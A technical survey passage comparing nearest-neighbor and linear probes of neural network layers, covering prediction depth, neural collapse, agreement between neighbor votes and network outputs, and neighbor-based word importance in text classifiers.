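They tested four models on 100 questions from each of four datasets. The table gives the results for CommonsenseQA, a set of questions about everyday knowledge.

| Model | Hard decision layer | Accuracy one layer earlier | Accuracy at that layer | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 25 of 36 | 26% | 87% | 86% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18 of 32 | 24% | 63% | 80% |
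| Granite-3.3-2B | 32 of 40 | 30% | 56% | 72% |
| Mistral-7B | 20 of 32 | 45% | 68% | 76% |

For each model, the layer was the same on nearly all the datasets, and fine-tuning Qwen and Llama barely moved it. Qwen's answers hardly improved after this layer, but Llama's accuracy rose by another 17 percentage points, so at least 17 of the 100 answers changed later.

The definition always identifies a layer, because the average rank has to improve most somewhere, but it does not require the answers to stay fixed after that layer. Accuracy in earlier layers may also be low because the output layer was trained only on the final representation and cannot decode answers encoded in another form.

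### Settled votes, available information and commitment

These studies support different claims, each of which needs its own experiment. The simplest is that the neighbor votes have settled by a certain layer. Recording the votes in all later layers establishes this for one choice of $k$ and distance measure. Repeating the count with other values of $k$, other distance measures, and networks from other training runs shows whether the result depends on a few neighbors.

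A stronger claim is that a layer already contains the information needed to classify an input. One can test this by training a probe on that layer and measuring its accuracy on new inputs. *Differentiable Kernel Ridge Regression for Deep Learning Pipelines* (2026) did this for VGG-19 and a vision transformer on CIFAR-10. Probes were usually most accurate with the top one or two layers removed.

Some researchers prefer simple probes, so that success is due to the representation, while others want the most powerful probe available, because a weak one can miss information (*Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, 2026). Later layers compute everything from earlier ones, so in principle the raw input contains at least as much information about the class as any later layer. In practice, a probe's accuracy shows how easily that probe can extract the class, and comparing it with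 the same probe's accuracy on the raw input shows how much the network's layers have helped. A wrong neighbor vote does not show that a layer lacks the information, because another probe may find it.

The strongest claim is that the network has committed to a class, meaning that the later layers no longer affect which class wins. In a weaker sense, an ordinary trained classifier is always committed, because the input and the fixed weights determine its output. Testing the stronger claim requires changing the computation. In ResNet18 and in language models, each block adds an update to the representation it receives. One could process a photograph of a cat up to layer 4, then replace the later updates with those computed for a photograph of a dog. If the output remains "cat", the later layers did not decide the class. Any replacement may disrupt the network, so the test also needs a control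 that uses updates from a different photograph of a cat.

Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal did not make such replacements, but their readings show what removing all layers after the hard decision layer would do. They suggest removing up to 44% of Llama's layers, which would lower its accuracy on CommonsenseQA from 80% to 63%. Qwen did not need its later layers on the same questions, but this depended on the format. On QASC, a set of science questions, its accuracy after layer 25 rose only from 70% to 72% when the options were labeled A to D, but from 57% to 77% when they were labeled with Roman numerals.

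## Nearest-neighbor probes and linear probes

The usual alternative to a neighbor vote is a linear probe, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) writes as

$$\hat y=g(W h_\ell+b).$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the representation at layer $\ell$. Training the probe fits the weights $W$ and offsets $b$ to labeled examples while the network stays fixed, and $g$ turns the resulting scores into a prediction. With two classes, this amounts to looking for a direction in the representation along which a threshold separates the classes.

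A nearest-neighbor probe has no weights to fit. It tests whether inputs of the same class already lie close together under a distance that treats every coordinate equally. It can fail completely where a linear probe succeeds, and vice versa.

### A class that neighbors miss

Suppose a layer represents each photograph with 101 numbers. The first is 1 for a cat and −1 for a dog. The other 100 are random noise with a standard deviation of 5, unrelated to the class. A linear probe can classify every photograph correctly by putting all its weight on the first number.

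The neighbor probe has no way to exclude the noise from its distances. Each noise coordinate adds an average of 2 × 5² = 50 to the squared distance between two photographs. The total is about 5,000, with a standard deviation of about 700 across pairs. A difference in class adds only (1 − (−1))² = 4. With 1,000 stored photographs of each class, the nearest one has the right label roughly 51% of the time.

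### A class that a line misses

Now suppose the layer has two coordinates. Photographs of cats lie close to (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and photographs of dogs lie close to (1, −1) or (−1, 1). This is an exclusive-or pattern, in which the class depends on whether the two signs match. Each photograph's nearest neighbors come from its own corner, so a neighbor vote is always right.

No line separates these classes. A linear score has the form $w_1x_1+w_2x_2+b$, and its values at the two cat corners add up to $2b$, as do its values at the two dog corners. To separate the classes, the score would have to be positive at both cat corners and negative at both dog corners, which would make $2b$ both positive and negative. The best line gets three of the four corners right.

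One more layer with two ReLU units could compute $|x_1+x_2|$, which is about 2 for cats and about 0 for dogs, and a linear probe on that value would separate the two classes perfectly. A jump in linear-probe accuracy from one layer to the next can therefore mean that the network has rearranged information that a nearest-neighbor probe could already use.

### Early and late layers

Baldock and colleagues compared the two kinds of probe after the convolutions of a VGG16 network trained on CIFAR-10. Logistic regression, a linear classifier, separated the whole training set after the first convolution. Neighbor voting was less accurate until the classes had clustered completely. They used neighbor votes to measure prediction depth. The comparison suggests that a linear probe would have been a poor choice because it would have given almost every training image, easy or hard, the same small depth.

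Perfect separation of the training set is weak evidence about the layer, though. After its ReLU, the first layer of VGG16 represents each photograph with 64 × 32 × 32 = 65,536 numbers, and CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images. When there are more numbers per example than examples, a linear classifier can almost always fit any labels, even random ones. (Before the ReLU, a convolution is only a linear map of the pixels, so a linear probe there can do no better than one on the raw photograph.)

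Cohen, Giryes and Sapiro (2018), in *DNN or k-NN*, compared neighbor voting with linear classifiers on the last hidden representation of three kinds of network, trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Neighbor voting with $k=30$, logistic regression and a linear support vector machine all reached the same test accuracy as the network itself. This does not necessarily contradict Baldock and colleagues, who found the gap in earlier layers.

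The two results are compatible. The network's output layer is a linear classifier applied to the last hidden layer, so a linear probe on that layer should do about as well as the network. If training has also gathered each class into a cluster, a nearest-neighbor probe will predict the same classes. A linear probe can find a direction that separates the classes many layers before they form clusters.

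Results for ResNet152 fit this account. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* trained linear probes on 75,000 ImageNet photographs from 300 classes and tested them on another 15,000. The probes' accuracy rose almost steadily through the layers, but the share of neighbors from the image's own class stayed low until layer 142 and then jumped. In a vision transformer, this share rose earlier and more gradually, reaching about 40% by block 12.

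The thesis explains that a linear probe can use the labels to separate classes that have no gap between them. If photographs filled a square evenly, with cats in the left half and dogs in the right, a line could separate them perfectly even though they formed no clusters. Neighbor votes would also work in this square, except near the border. Neighbor votes fail when the data vary more along many other directions than along the one that separates the classes, as in the example with 100 noise coordinates.

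Supervised contrastive training pulls examples of the same class together, so nearest-neighbor and linear probes should give similar results afterwards, as they did in Feeney and Hughes's networks.

| Dataset | Training loss | Linear probe | Single nearest neighbor |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Supervised contrastive | 95.78% | 95.53% |
| CIFAR-10 | SINCERE | 95.93% | 95.88% |
| CIFAR-100 | Supervised contrastive | 75.96% | 76.54% |
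| CIFAR-100 | SINCERE | 75.86% | 76.23% |

The largest gap between the two kinds of probe is 0.58 percentage points, and on CIFAR-100 the nearest-neighbor probes did slightly better. Feeney and Hughes chose their training settings by single-nearest-neighbor accuracy on held-out images, which may have slightly favored the nearest-neighbor probes.

### The number of dimensions

The gap between the probes can also depend on how many dimensions the representation has. *Minimalistic Unsupervised Representation Learning with the Sparse Manifold Transform* (Chen, Yun and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to build image representations without a deep network. The method records which of 8,192 stored patches each small patch of an image resembles. A linear map then shortens this description and places patches from the same image close together. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 as the number of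 dimensions kept for each patch increases.

| Dimensions per patch | 50 | 210 | 500 | 1,600 | 3,200 | 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbor vote | 74.7% | 78.6% | 79.4% | 79.0% | 77.9% | 75.2% |
| Linear probe | 69.0% | 77.0% | 79.7% | 80.8% | 81.0% | 80.4% |

With few dimensions, nearest-neighbor probes are more accurate than linear probes, probably because they can follow curved boundaries between classes. Their accuracy peaks at 500 dimensions and then falls by more than four points, while the accuracy of linear probes stays between 80% and 81%.

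The design of the linear map probably explains the fall. The map scales all dimensions to the same size, and the ones it adds last are the least useful for telling which patches belong together. These later dimensions count as much as the first ones when computing a distance, but a linear probe can give them small weights.

Keeping the directions of greatest variance does not solve the problem. When Chen and colleagues used principal component analysis to choose 500 dimensions, nearest-neighbor accuracy was only 59.9%.

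### Scale and dominant coordinates

A single coordinate with large values can determine which examples are neighbors. In the example with 101 numbers, one extra noise coordinate with a standard deviation of 50 would add as much to the average squared distance as the other 100 noise coordinates together.

Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation is a common precaution. In the original example, noise then contributes about 200 to the squared distance, with a standard deviation of 28, while a difference in class still adds 4. The nearest of the 2,000 stored photographs now has the right label about two-thirds of the time, and a vote among 30 neighbors is right about 90% of the time. But rescaling can do harm, because it enlarges small coordinates even when they carry no information.

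Neighbor votes can change even when the network's predictions do not. If the 101 numbers are the last hidden layer, multiplying the first number by 100 and dividing the output weights applied to it by 100 would leave every class score the same. But a difference in class would now add 40,000 to the squared distance, and neighbor votes would go from near chance to perfect. A linear probe could reach the same accuracy before and after the change by adjusting its weight on the first number.

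*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) argues from this kind of case that a family of probes should be stable under affine changes of coordinates, which combine a linear map with a shift. Two networks can perform the same computation in different coordinates, and a probe meant to reveal structure in the representation should not depend on the choice of coordinates. Neighbor voting with a fixed distance fails this requirement. Linear probes meet it but miss the exclusive-or pattern. A probe that can also multiply pairs of coordinates meets the requirement and detects the pattern, because the product $x_1x_2$ is positive for cats and negative for dogs.

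In practice, linear probes also depend somewhat on scale, because training usually penalizes large weights or stops before the fit is exact. Balestriero and LeCun (2025), in *LeJEPA*, study which shape of representation is best for a probe when the task is not known in advance. They prove that a linear probe's fitted weights vary least from one training sample to another when the representation has equal variance in every direction. For example, if two directions have variances $v_1$ and $v_2$, the total variance of their weights is proportional to $1/v_1+1/v_2$. This sum is 2 when both variances are 1, and 10.5 when they are 1.9 and 0.1.

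They also studied the Nadaraya-Watson estimator and a probe that averages the labels of all examples within a fixed radius. Under some smoothness conditions, both have the least systematic error when the representations follow an isotropic Gaussian, which has the same spread in every direction. This recommendation is for unknown tasks. If the task is known, an uneven representation can work better for nearest-neighbor probes, for example when it is stretched along the coordinate that separates the classes.

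### The choice of k

A single neighbor may be mislabeled or unusual, and a larger $k$ reduces its influence. If $k$ is too large, however, the vote includes examples from other clusters. Suppose each corner of the exclusive-or pattern has 25 stored photographs. With $k=25$, a cat photograph at (1, 1) gets all its votes from its own corner. With $k=75$, the value Papernot and McDaniel used for DkNN, the vote also includes the two dog corners, at a distance of 2, but not the other cat corner, at a distance of 2.83. Dog wins 50 to 25, and every other photograph in the dataset also gets the wrong label.

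The choice of $k$ had little effect on Baldock and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10, where each class has thousands of training images. It matters more when classes are small or form several small clusters.

The result of a nearest-neighbor probe also depends on how it is scored. *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026) computes a vote among 50 neighbors, weighted by cosine similarity. It also reports recall at $k$, the share of inputs with at least one neighbor of the right class among the closest $k$. Recall cannot fall as $k$ grows, and it can be high even for a useless representation. With ten equally common classes and randomly chosen neighbors, recall at 20 would be 88%, while a vote would be right about 10% of the time.

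### Checking what the probe has learned

A probe that trains on labels may learn the task instead of measuring what the network has computed. In the example with 101 numbers, a linear probe can fit random labels for up to 102 photographs. High accuracy on new inputs rules out pure memorization, but the probe may still have learned the classes from features that any network would preserve.

*Decodable but Not Actionable* (2026) warns that high linear-probe accuracy does not by itself show that the network learned the representation during pretraining. One control is to run the same probe on an untrained network with the same architecture. This baseline can be hard to beat, because convolutional networks with random weights already produce features useful for classification.

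Another control is to give the probe a task that the network had no reason to learn. For text, each word can be given a random label that stays the same in every sentence. A probe can then label words correctly in new sentences only by memorizing each word's label. If it does nearly as well on this control task as on the real one, its success on the real task is weak evidence about what the network learned. *ChaosProbe* (2026) advises interpreting probe results alongside such control tasks and the probe's capacity, which is how complicated a rule it can learn.

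Cohen and colleagues trained whole networks on random labels and found that their probes could recover these labels only in the last layers. This suggests that the probes were not memorizing the labels on their own, since they should then have fitted them in earlier layers too.

Neighbor probes also need controls, even though they fit no weights. They store labels, and with enough labeled examples they can learn a task even from raw pixels, as Cover and Hart's bound implies. They do have fewer settings to choose than linear probes. *Loss-Invariant Projections as Passive Probes of Learned Representations* (2026) points out that a linear probe's result depends partly on how it is fitted, so a fair comparison between layers has to use the same penalty, training time and number of examples for each layer.

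None of these controls shows that the network uses what the probe finds. In the first example, a linear probe would still classify every example correctly if the output layer gave the class coordinate a weight of zero. *Decodable but Not Actionable* therefore separately measures whether a probe can read a property from a language model, whether the model's answers reflect it, and whether changing the internal representation changes those answers.

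### Separable classes in language models

*Your Language Model May Think Too Rigidly* (2025) compared the two kinds of probe on a language model's attention values, which determine how much the model draws on each earlier token. The questions were padded with redundant information. Neighbor voting could distinguish tasks with different amounts of padding, but its F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was relatively low. The paper preferred linear probes, explaining that information tends to gather on the first few tokens, which makes it hard to weight all the attention values appropriately. The example with 100 noise coordinates has a similar problem.

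A class can also be separable at a layer where the model cannot yet express it. Choraria, Gerogiannis and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Gated Associative Retrieval*, describe a two-stage pattern across layers when a language model learns a task from a few solved examples in the prompt. They credit the pattern to Yang and colleagues. Inputs first form clusters by class in the early to middle layers. The clusters line up with the directions that the output layer maps to the label words only in later layers. Between these stages, a linear probe or a neighbor vote may classify an input correctly even though applying the model's own output layer to the same activations gives a wrong answer.

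Choraria and colleagues separated these two stages in an experiment. They had Llama-3-8B classify film reviews as positive or negative and measured the average change in its representations when the prompt included solved examples. They then added this average change, as a vector, to the representation of every review processed without examples. With the best choice of layers and strength, accuracy reached about 86%, compared with about 95% when the examples were in the prompt.

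Adding the same vector to every review leaves the distances between reviews unchanged, and a linear probe can cancel it by adjusting $b$, so neither probe's results would change. The vector shifts each label word's score by the same amount for every review, so it cannot change how the reviews rank on "positive" relative to "negative". The representations that the model computed without examples must already have contained most of the information needed to tell the reviews apart.

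## How often neighbor votes match the network's own decision

Agreement is the share of inputs on which neighbor voting and the network's own output choose the same class. Cohen and colleagues define it as a probability:

$$P_{\text{SAME}}=P\bigl(f_{\text{kNN}}(x)=f_{\text{net}}(x)\bigr).$$

The true label doesn't appear in this definition, so the vote and the network also agree when they make the same mistake.

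### Agreement and accuracy

Two classifiers with equal accuracy can still disagree often, because they may make their errors on different inputs. If their accuracies are $a$ and $b$, the share $D$ of inputs on which they disagree satisfies

$$|a-b|\le D\le \min\{1,\,(1-a)+(1-b)\}.$$

The lower limit holds because the more accurate classifier must be right and the other wrong on at least a fraction $|a-b|$ of all inputs. The upper limit holds because two correct answers are always the same, so every disagreement involves at least one error.

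On SVHN, Papernot and McDaniel measured accuracies of 90.6% for the softmax and 90.9% for DkNN. The two could therefore disagree on from 0.3% to 18.5% of the test images.

High agreement is less impressive on an easy dataset. On MNIST, with accuracies of 99.2% and 99.1%, the two methods have to agree on at least 98.3% of the images. Uneven classes also raise agreement. Suppose two classifiers ignore the input and each answer "cat" at random 90% of the time and "dog" otherwise. They agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of inputs by chance. Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this:

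$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. With $p_e=0.82$, an observed agreement of 94% gives a kappa of only 0.67.

### Agreement from layer to layer

*Behavior of k-NN as an Instance-Based Explanation Method* (Yadav and Chaudhuri, 2021) compared each network's prediction with the label of the single nearest training image for 1,000 test images per dataset.

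| Dataset | Layer | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | First convolution | 96.2% |
| MNIST | Last layer | 99.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | First convolution | 32.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | After the three main blocks | 75.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | After pooling | 87.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Last layer | 88.1% |

Neighbor voting on raw pixels already classifies about 96% of MNIST digits correctly, so the network contributes little to the high agreement at its first layer. On CIFAR-10, the network's own processing produces most of the agreement.

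Cohen and colleagues used 30 neighbors in the last hidden layer and found that agreement with the network rose during training, approaching 100% for the deepest networks. The 88.1% agreement on CIFAR-10 may be lower because it was measured with a single neighbor, which is more likely to be unusual, and because the networks differed. Linear classifiers fitted to the same layer also agreed with the network very often, so high agreement is not specific to neighbor voting.

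For networks that had memorized random labels, Cohen and colleagues compared probabilities instead of chosen classes. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_i p_i\log\frac{p_i}{q_i},$$

where $p_i$ is the share of neighbor votes for class $i$ and $q_i$ is the network's probability for it. Once a network had memorized all the random labels, the divergence approached zero on the training images but rose on the test images. With real labels, it followed the same trend on both. Cohen and colleagues concluded that a network behaves like a neighbor vote on new data only when it generalizes well.

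However, the divergence doesn't measure how often the classes match. If 20 of 30 votes are for cat and the network gives cat a probability of 0.99, both predict cat, but the divergence is 0.91. If 16 of 30 votes are for cat and the network gives dog a probability of 0.51, the predictions differ, but the divergence is only 0.004. A network that has memorized random labels is probably confident about many test images whose neighbors have mixed labels, and this alone would raise the divergence.

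*Neural Network Memorization Dissection* (2019) also found that networks can memorize the same data in many different ways, whereas the training examples and settings completely determine a nearest-neighbor classifier.

Agreement does not always rise with depth. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* compared three models with nearly equal accuracy, using votes among five neighbors. For TabICLv2, average agreement over 49 datasets rose from 81.7% with the raw table columns to 88.5% after the first layer of its main network and 93.6% at the last. For TabPFNv2, it fell from 81.3% with the raw columns to 56.1% at the last layer. For Mitra, tested on 45 datasets, it peaked at 84.5% in layer 7 of 12 and fell to 77.7% by the end.

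The voting rule matters too. Weighting the rows by distance, with a fitted temperature, raised agreement at TabPFNv2's layer 9 from 56.1% to 83.7%.

### High accuracy without measured agreement

In *Obtaining Example-Based Explanations from Deep Neural Networks*, Dong, Boström and colleagues (2025) present EBE-DNN, which takes an ordinary neighbor vote in one chosen layer of a trained network. They describe its examples as aligned with the network's decision-making but report only accuracy.

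The experiments covered all 20 convolutional layers of a ResNet18. On CIFAR-10, the neighbor vote was about as accurate as the network when it used layer 16 or layer 19, but much less accurate with layer 15. The number of neighbors mattered less than the layer, and ten neighbors gave the best balance between accuracy and a short list of examples. On MNIST, almost every layer gave a vote more accurate than the network, and the middle layers gave the most accurate votes.

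Higher accuracy makes a neighbor vote a better classifier, but it is a problem when the vote is used to explain the network. A vote that is one percentage point more accurate than the network must disagree with it on at least 1% of inputs. When the vote corrects one of the network's errors, its examples support a decision that the network did not make. For explanation, it would make more sense to choose the layer whose votes agree with the network most often, which may not be the layer whose votes are most accurate.

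### Neural collapse

Long training can make late layers agree with the output almost automatically. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained three types of network on seven image datasets, and continued after the networks classified almost every training image correctly. In the last hidden layer, they observed four changes, which they call neural collapse:

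- The representations of each class shrink toward their average, the class center.
- The class centers spread out symmetrically around their overall average. They become equally far from it and as far apart from each other as possible, with angles of 120° for three classes and about 96° for ten.
- The output weights for each class line up with its center.
- The network's decision becomes the same as choosing the class with the nearest center.

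The nearest-center rule follows from the symmetry. Let $h$ be the representation of a new input and $\mu_c$ the center of class $c$, both measured from the overall average. Then

$$\lVert h-\mu_c\rVert^2=\lVert h\rVert^2-2\,\mu_c\cdot h+\lVert\mu_c\rVert^2.$$

The first and last terms are the same for every class, the last because all the centers are equally far from the average. So the nearest center is the one with the largest product $\mu_c\cdot h$. The output weights point in the same directions as the centers and have equal lengths, so the same class also gets the highest score.

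If the collapse is complete, a neighbor vote matches the network's decision. All the training cats are at one point and all the training dogs at another, so the nearest $k$ examples all come from the class with the nearest center, as long as that class has at least $k$ examples. This holds for any new input, even one between the centers. But because the vote is then always unanimous, it doesn't show when a decision was close. A photograph barely closer to the cats than to the dogs still gets 30 votes out of 30 for cat.

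Real networks only approach this state. According to *MahaVar* (2026), complete collapse requires training long after the network stops making errors on the training set, although the trend appears earlier. *Linguistic Collapse* (2024) lists other conditions associated with collapse, including equal class sizes and noise-free labels.

Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, measured the spread within classes relative to the distance between class centers. It usually became very small on the training images, though less so on CIFAR-10, SVHN and STL-10 (another set of photographs). On test images, it never became negligible with any dataset or network they tried. They also argue that full collapse of new inputs onto the correct centers is unrealistic, because it would make the best possible classification available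 even from a network trained on only ten images.

Small departures from the ideal geometry matter for test inputs that lie between the centers. If the output weights for "dog" are slightly longer than those for "cat", the network's boundary lies a little closer to the cat center than to the dog center. The network then classifies a photograph between that boundary and the midpoint as a dog, even though the photograph's nearest neighbors are cats.

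Papyan and colleagues compared their networks' decisions on test images with the class whose training center was nearest, and disagreement tended toward zero as training continued. So the two rules can agree on almost all new inputs even though the features of those inputs have not collapsed onto the class centers.

In a preliminary experiment with a small MNIST network, Hui and colleagues found that the last hidden layer collapsed first and most, and the first layer least. This would explain why neighbor votes in early layers often differ from the final decision. *Nearest Class-Center Simplification through Intermediate Layers* (Ben-Shaul and Dekel, 2022) compared the network's decision with the nearest-center rule applied at each layer. The two disagreed less in deeper layers, both in image networks and in the language model BERT.

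But nearest centers and nearest neighbors can give different answers in a layer that has not collapsed. In the exclusive-or pattern described earlier, the cat and dog centers are both at (0, 0), so the nearest-center rule cannot tell the classes apart, while a neighbor vote is always right.

### What disagreement can reveal

When the vote and the network disagree, at least one of them is wrong. If they are equally accurate, the network is wrong in at least half of their disagreements, because the network alone is wrong as often as the vote alone is.

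Suppose the network and the neighbor vote are each 90% accurate and disagree on 4% of inputs. The network is then wrong on at least half of those inputs, compared with 10% of all inputs. But those inputs include at most 40% of the network's errors, so the vote agrees with the network on at least 60% of them. As the two agree more often, disagreement can reveal fewer errors, and if they always agree, it reveals none.

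Some disagreements come from ambiguous inputs. *The Misclassification Likelihood Matrix* (2024) compared the class a network predicted with the class whose center was nearest, measuring distance between softmax outputs instead of hidden representations. Only two of the correctly classified MNIST training images were closest to the center of another digit. One was a 6 for which the network gave both 5 and 6 a high probability. The probability of 6 was higher, but the output was slightly closer to the center for 5. *Explorations of the Softmax Space* (2025) contrasts this image with a clear 6, to which the network gave a probability of 0.993 and whose output was closest to the center for 6.

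Disagreement can also reveal faulty training labels. Rajani, Krause and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining and Improving Model Behavior with k Nearest Neighbor Representations*, studied networks that decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They deliberately mislabeled 10% of 1,666 training examples. When BERT's prediction for a held-out input differed from the label of the nearest training example, they flagged that training example as suspicious.

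The method flagged about 145 examples, of which 122 (84%) were mislabeled. It found 73% of all the mislabeled examples. Finding as many by ranking examples by training loss would require checking about 65% of the training set. Random errors like these are probably easier to find than human annotators' mistakes, which tend to involve ambiguous cases.

Rare subgroups can make the neighbor vote disagree with the network even when the labels and the network are both right. Suppose the training set has only eight ostriches, and the network has learned to put them on the "bird" side of its boundary, near many large mammals. A vote among 30 neighbors can include at most eight ostriches, so the result may be "mammal". Rajani and colleagues saw a similar effect in a plot of one network's representations, where neighbor voting corrected some errors but did slightly worse on much smaller clusters.

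Disagreement alone doesn't show which of these causes is responsible. Someone would have to look at the input, the neighbors and their labels.

### Combining the vote with the softmax

Combining the two outputs can change a prediction only if they disagree. Rajani and colleagues keep the network's prediction if its softmax confidence is above a threshold $\tau$, and otherwise use the neighbors:

$$\hat y=\begin{cases}\arg\max_y\,p_{\text{net}}(y\mid x) & \text{if }\max_y p_{\text{net}}(y\mid x)>\tau,\\ \arg\max_y\,p_{\text{kNN}}(y\mid x) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

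As in DWAC, the neighbor probabilities are a weighted average of labels, but the average covers only the $k$ closest training examples in the last layer and has an adjustable temperature $\tau$. Rajani and colleagues chose $\tau$ for each model and dataset using held-out examples. They adapted the method from a language model that mixes the neighbor probabilities with the network's own, whereas their method switches between the two.

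| Test set | BERT | BERT with neighbors | RoBERTa | RoBERTa with neighbors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (trained on 1,666 pairs) | 75.7% | 75.8% | 82.8% | 82.8% |
| SNLI with edited sentences added | 70.5% | 71.0% | 76.8% | 77.3% |
| ANLI (written to fool earlier models) | 47.2% | 48.5% | 44.4% | 47.9% |
| HANS (shared words are misleading) | 52.4% | 52.4% | 59.3% | 59.6% |

The only large gain was for RoBERTa on ANLI, where using neighbors added about 112 correct answers out of 3,200. RoBERTa had started below BERT on this dataset, and this gain brought it to about the same level. On SNLI with edited sentences, a gain of 0.5 points is about ten answers out of 2,000, which could easily be due to chance.

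The thresholds on ANLI were 0.95 for BERT and 0.96 for RoBERTa, so the neighbors also decided many cases where the network was fairly confident. This suggests that high softmax confidence was not a reliable sign of a correct answer on these examples.

Overall accuracy can also hide a trade-off. On one part of HANS, using neighbors raised BERT's accuracy from 18.2% to 24.6% on pairs where the second sentence does not follow from the first. Accuracy on such pairs also rose or stayed the same in the other two parts, but BERT's overall HANS accuracy did not change, so it must have become less accurate on pairs where the second sentence does follow.

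### Agreement without neighbor lookup

Even perfect agreement between the neighbor vote and the network's decision would not show that the network decides by comparing neighbors, because an ordinary softmax network doesn't use the training examples when it predicts. After complete neural collapse, the output layer, the nearest class center and the neighbor vote all choose the same class, so we can't tell from their agreement which of them describes the network's computation.

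In the last layer of TabICLv2, a tabular model, choosing the nearest class average was about as accurate as the neighbor vote (85.4% and 85.6%) and matched the model's output about equally often. TabPFNv2, another tabular model, agreed with its neighbors much less often. However, *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* found that a vote weighted by TabPFNv2's attention at layer 9 had an average correlation of 0.89 with the model's probabilities. Forcing that layer to attend equally to all rows cut accuracy from 87% to 49%, which shows that the model does depend on which rows it attends to. Low agreement with the nearest rows therefore doesn't rule out a lookup that uses a different, learned measure of similarity.

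The neighbors may still have influenced the network during training. To test this, Yadav and Chaudhuri removed the nearest neighbors of a test image from the training set and trained a new network. On CIFAR-10, 21.2% of the predictions changed after they removed one neighbor, and 19.5% changed after they removed 20. One image out of 50,000 is unlikely to have such a large effect, so most of the changes probably came from retraining itself. Removing random images instead would have tested this explanation, but they report no such control. On MNIST, at most 1% of the predictions changed.

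Rajani and colleagues removed the 10% of training examples that appeared most often as neighbors of other training examples, and BERT's performance fell by 4.6%. As a control, they removed the same number at random, and performance fell by 1.2%. Frequently retrieved examples were thus more important for training than random ones. But the experiment measured performance over the whole test set, so it doesn't show that a particular prediction depended on its own neighbors.

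## Finding the words that matter with neighbor votes

A neighbor vote alone doesn't show which parts of the input led to it. Wallace and colleagues found the training texts that DkNN retrieved hard to interpret, but they used the votes to score each word of the input. They deleted the word, searched for neighbors again and counted how many votes the prediction lost.

### Deleting one word at a time

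Leave-one-out importance usually relies on softmax confidence. Let $x$ be a text, $y$ the class predicted for it, and $x_{-i}$ the same text without word $i$. The importance of the word is

$$g_{\text{conf}}(w_i)=f(y\mid x)-f(y\mid x_{-i}),$$

where $f$ is the softmax probability. If deleting "wonderful" lowers the confidence in "positive" from 0.95 to 0.60, the word's importance is 0.35. A negative value means that the word counted against the prediction.

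A faster method estimates this change from the gradient, as $\frac{\partial f}{\partial v_i}\cdot v_i$, where $v_i$ is the word's vector. It treats the network as linear, which may be a poor approximation for a change as large as deleting a word.

Wallace and colleagues replaced softmax confidence with conformity, the share of neighbor votes for the predicted class. With $l$ layers, $k$ neighbors per layer and $V_y(x)$ votes for $y$,

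$$c(y\mid x)=\frac{V_y(x)}{lk},\qquad g_{\text{vote}}(w_i)=c(y\mid x)-c(y\mid x_{-i})=\frac{V_y(x)-V_y(x_{-i})}{lk}.$$

Their reason was that networks can be very confident about meaningless text, so softmax confidence may not show whether useful words are present.

The neighbor search needs vectors of the same size for texts of any length. Wallace and colleagues used two kinds of network to produce them. A bidirectional LSTM reads the words in order, in both directions, and its final state represents the whole text. A convolutional network produces a vector for each short run of words, then keeps the largest value of each coordinate across those vectors. For example, (1, 4), (3, 2) and (0, 5) become (3, 5).

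The LSTM network had five layers to search and the convolutional network had four. With $k=75$, that gives 375 and 300 votes.

### Steps of one vote

Suppose the five-layer network classifies "a warm, funny and moving film" as positive.

| Text | Votes for "positive" | Conformity | Fall in conformity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 360 | 0.960 | |
| Without "warm" | 360 | 0.960 | 0 |
| Without "funny" | 359 | 0.957 | 0.003 |
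| Without "moving" | 360 | 0.960 | 0 |
| Without all three | 150 | 0.400 | 0.560 |

Importance can change only in steps of 1/375, or about 0.003. Deleting all three adjectives removes 210 votes, but each one seems unimportant on its own because the other two keep the representation among positive reviews. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this failure, giving the example of a review that expresses its sentiment in four different ways. Softmax confidence usually changes with every deletion because it varies continuously. Training methods that make neighbor votes more unanimous would probably make the problem worse.

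The display can then mislead in the opposite direction, by exaggerating a word's importance. Wallace and colleagues divide each word's importance by the total for the sentence before coloring it. In the example, if deleting "a", "and" or "film" changed no votes, "funny" would get all the importance even though deleting it moves only one vote out of 375. Showing the number of lost votes beside the colors would prevent this.

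### Results on text

Using neighbor votes hardly changed accuracy on the six tasks. All figures are percentages.

| Task | LSTM, softmax | LSTM, DkNN | Convolutional, softmax | Convolutional, DkNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews (SST) | 86.7 | 86.6 | 85.7 | 85.8 |
| Customer reviews | 82.7 | 82.5 | 83.3 | 83.4 |
| Question topics (TREC) | 91.5 | 91.3 | 92.8 | 92.4 |
| Opinion polarity (MPQA) | 88.9 | 88.6 | 89.1 | 88.7 |
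| Subjectivity | 94.8 | 94.9 | 93.5 | 93.1 |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 81.2 | 81.0 | not reported | not reported |

DkNN was slightly less accurate in eight of the eleven comparisons.

Wallace and colleagues counted a word in the movie reviews as highlighted if it had at least 5% of the sentence's total importance. The reviews average 20.23 words, of which conformity highlighted 3.65, the gradient 5.32 and softmax confidence 5.79. In the examples they printed, the two softmax-based methods colored nearly half the words, including neutral ones such as "fiction".

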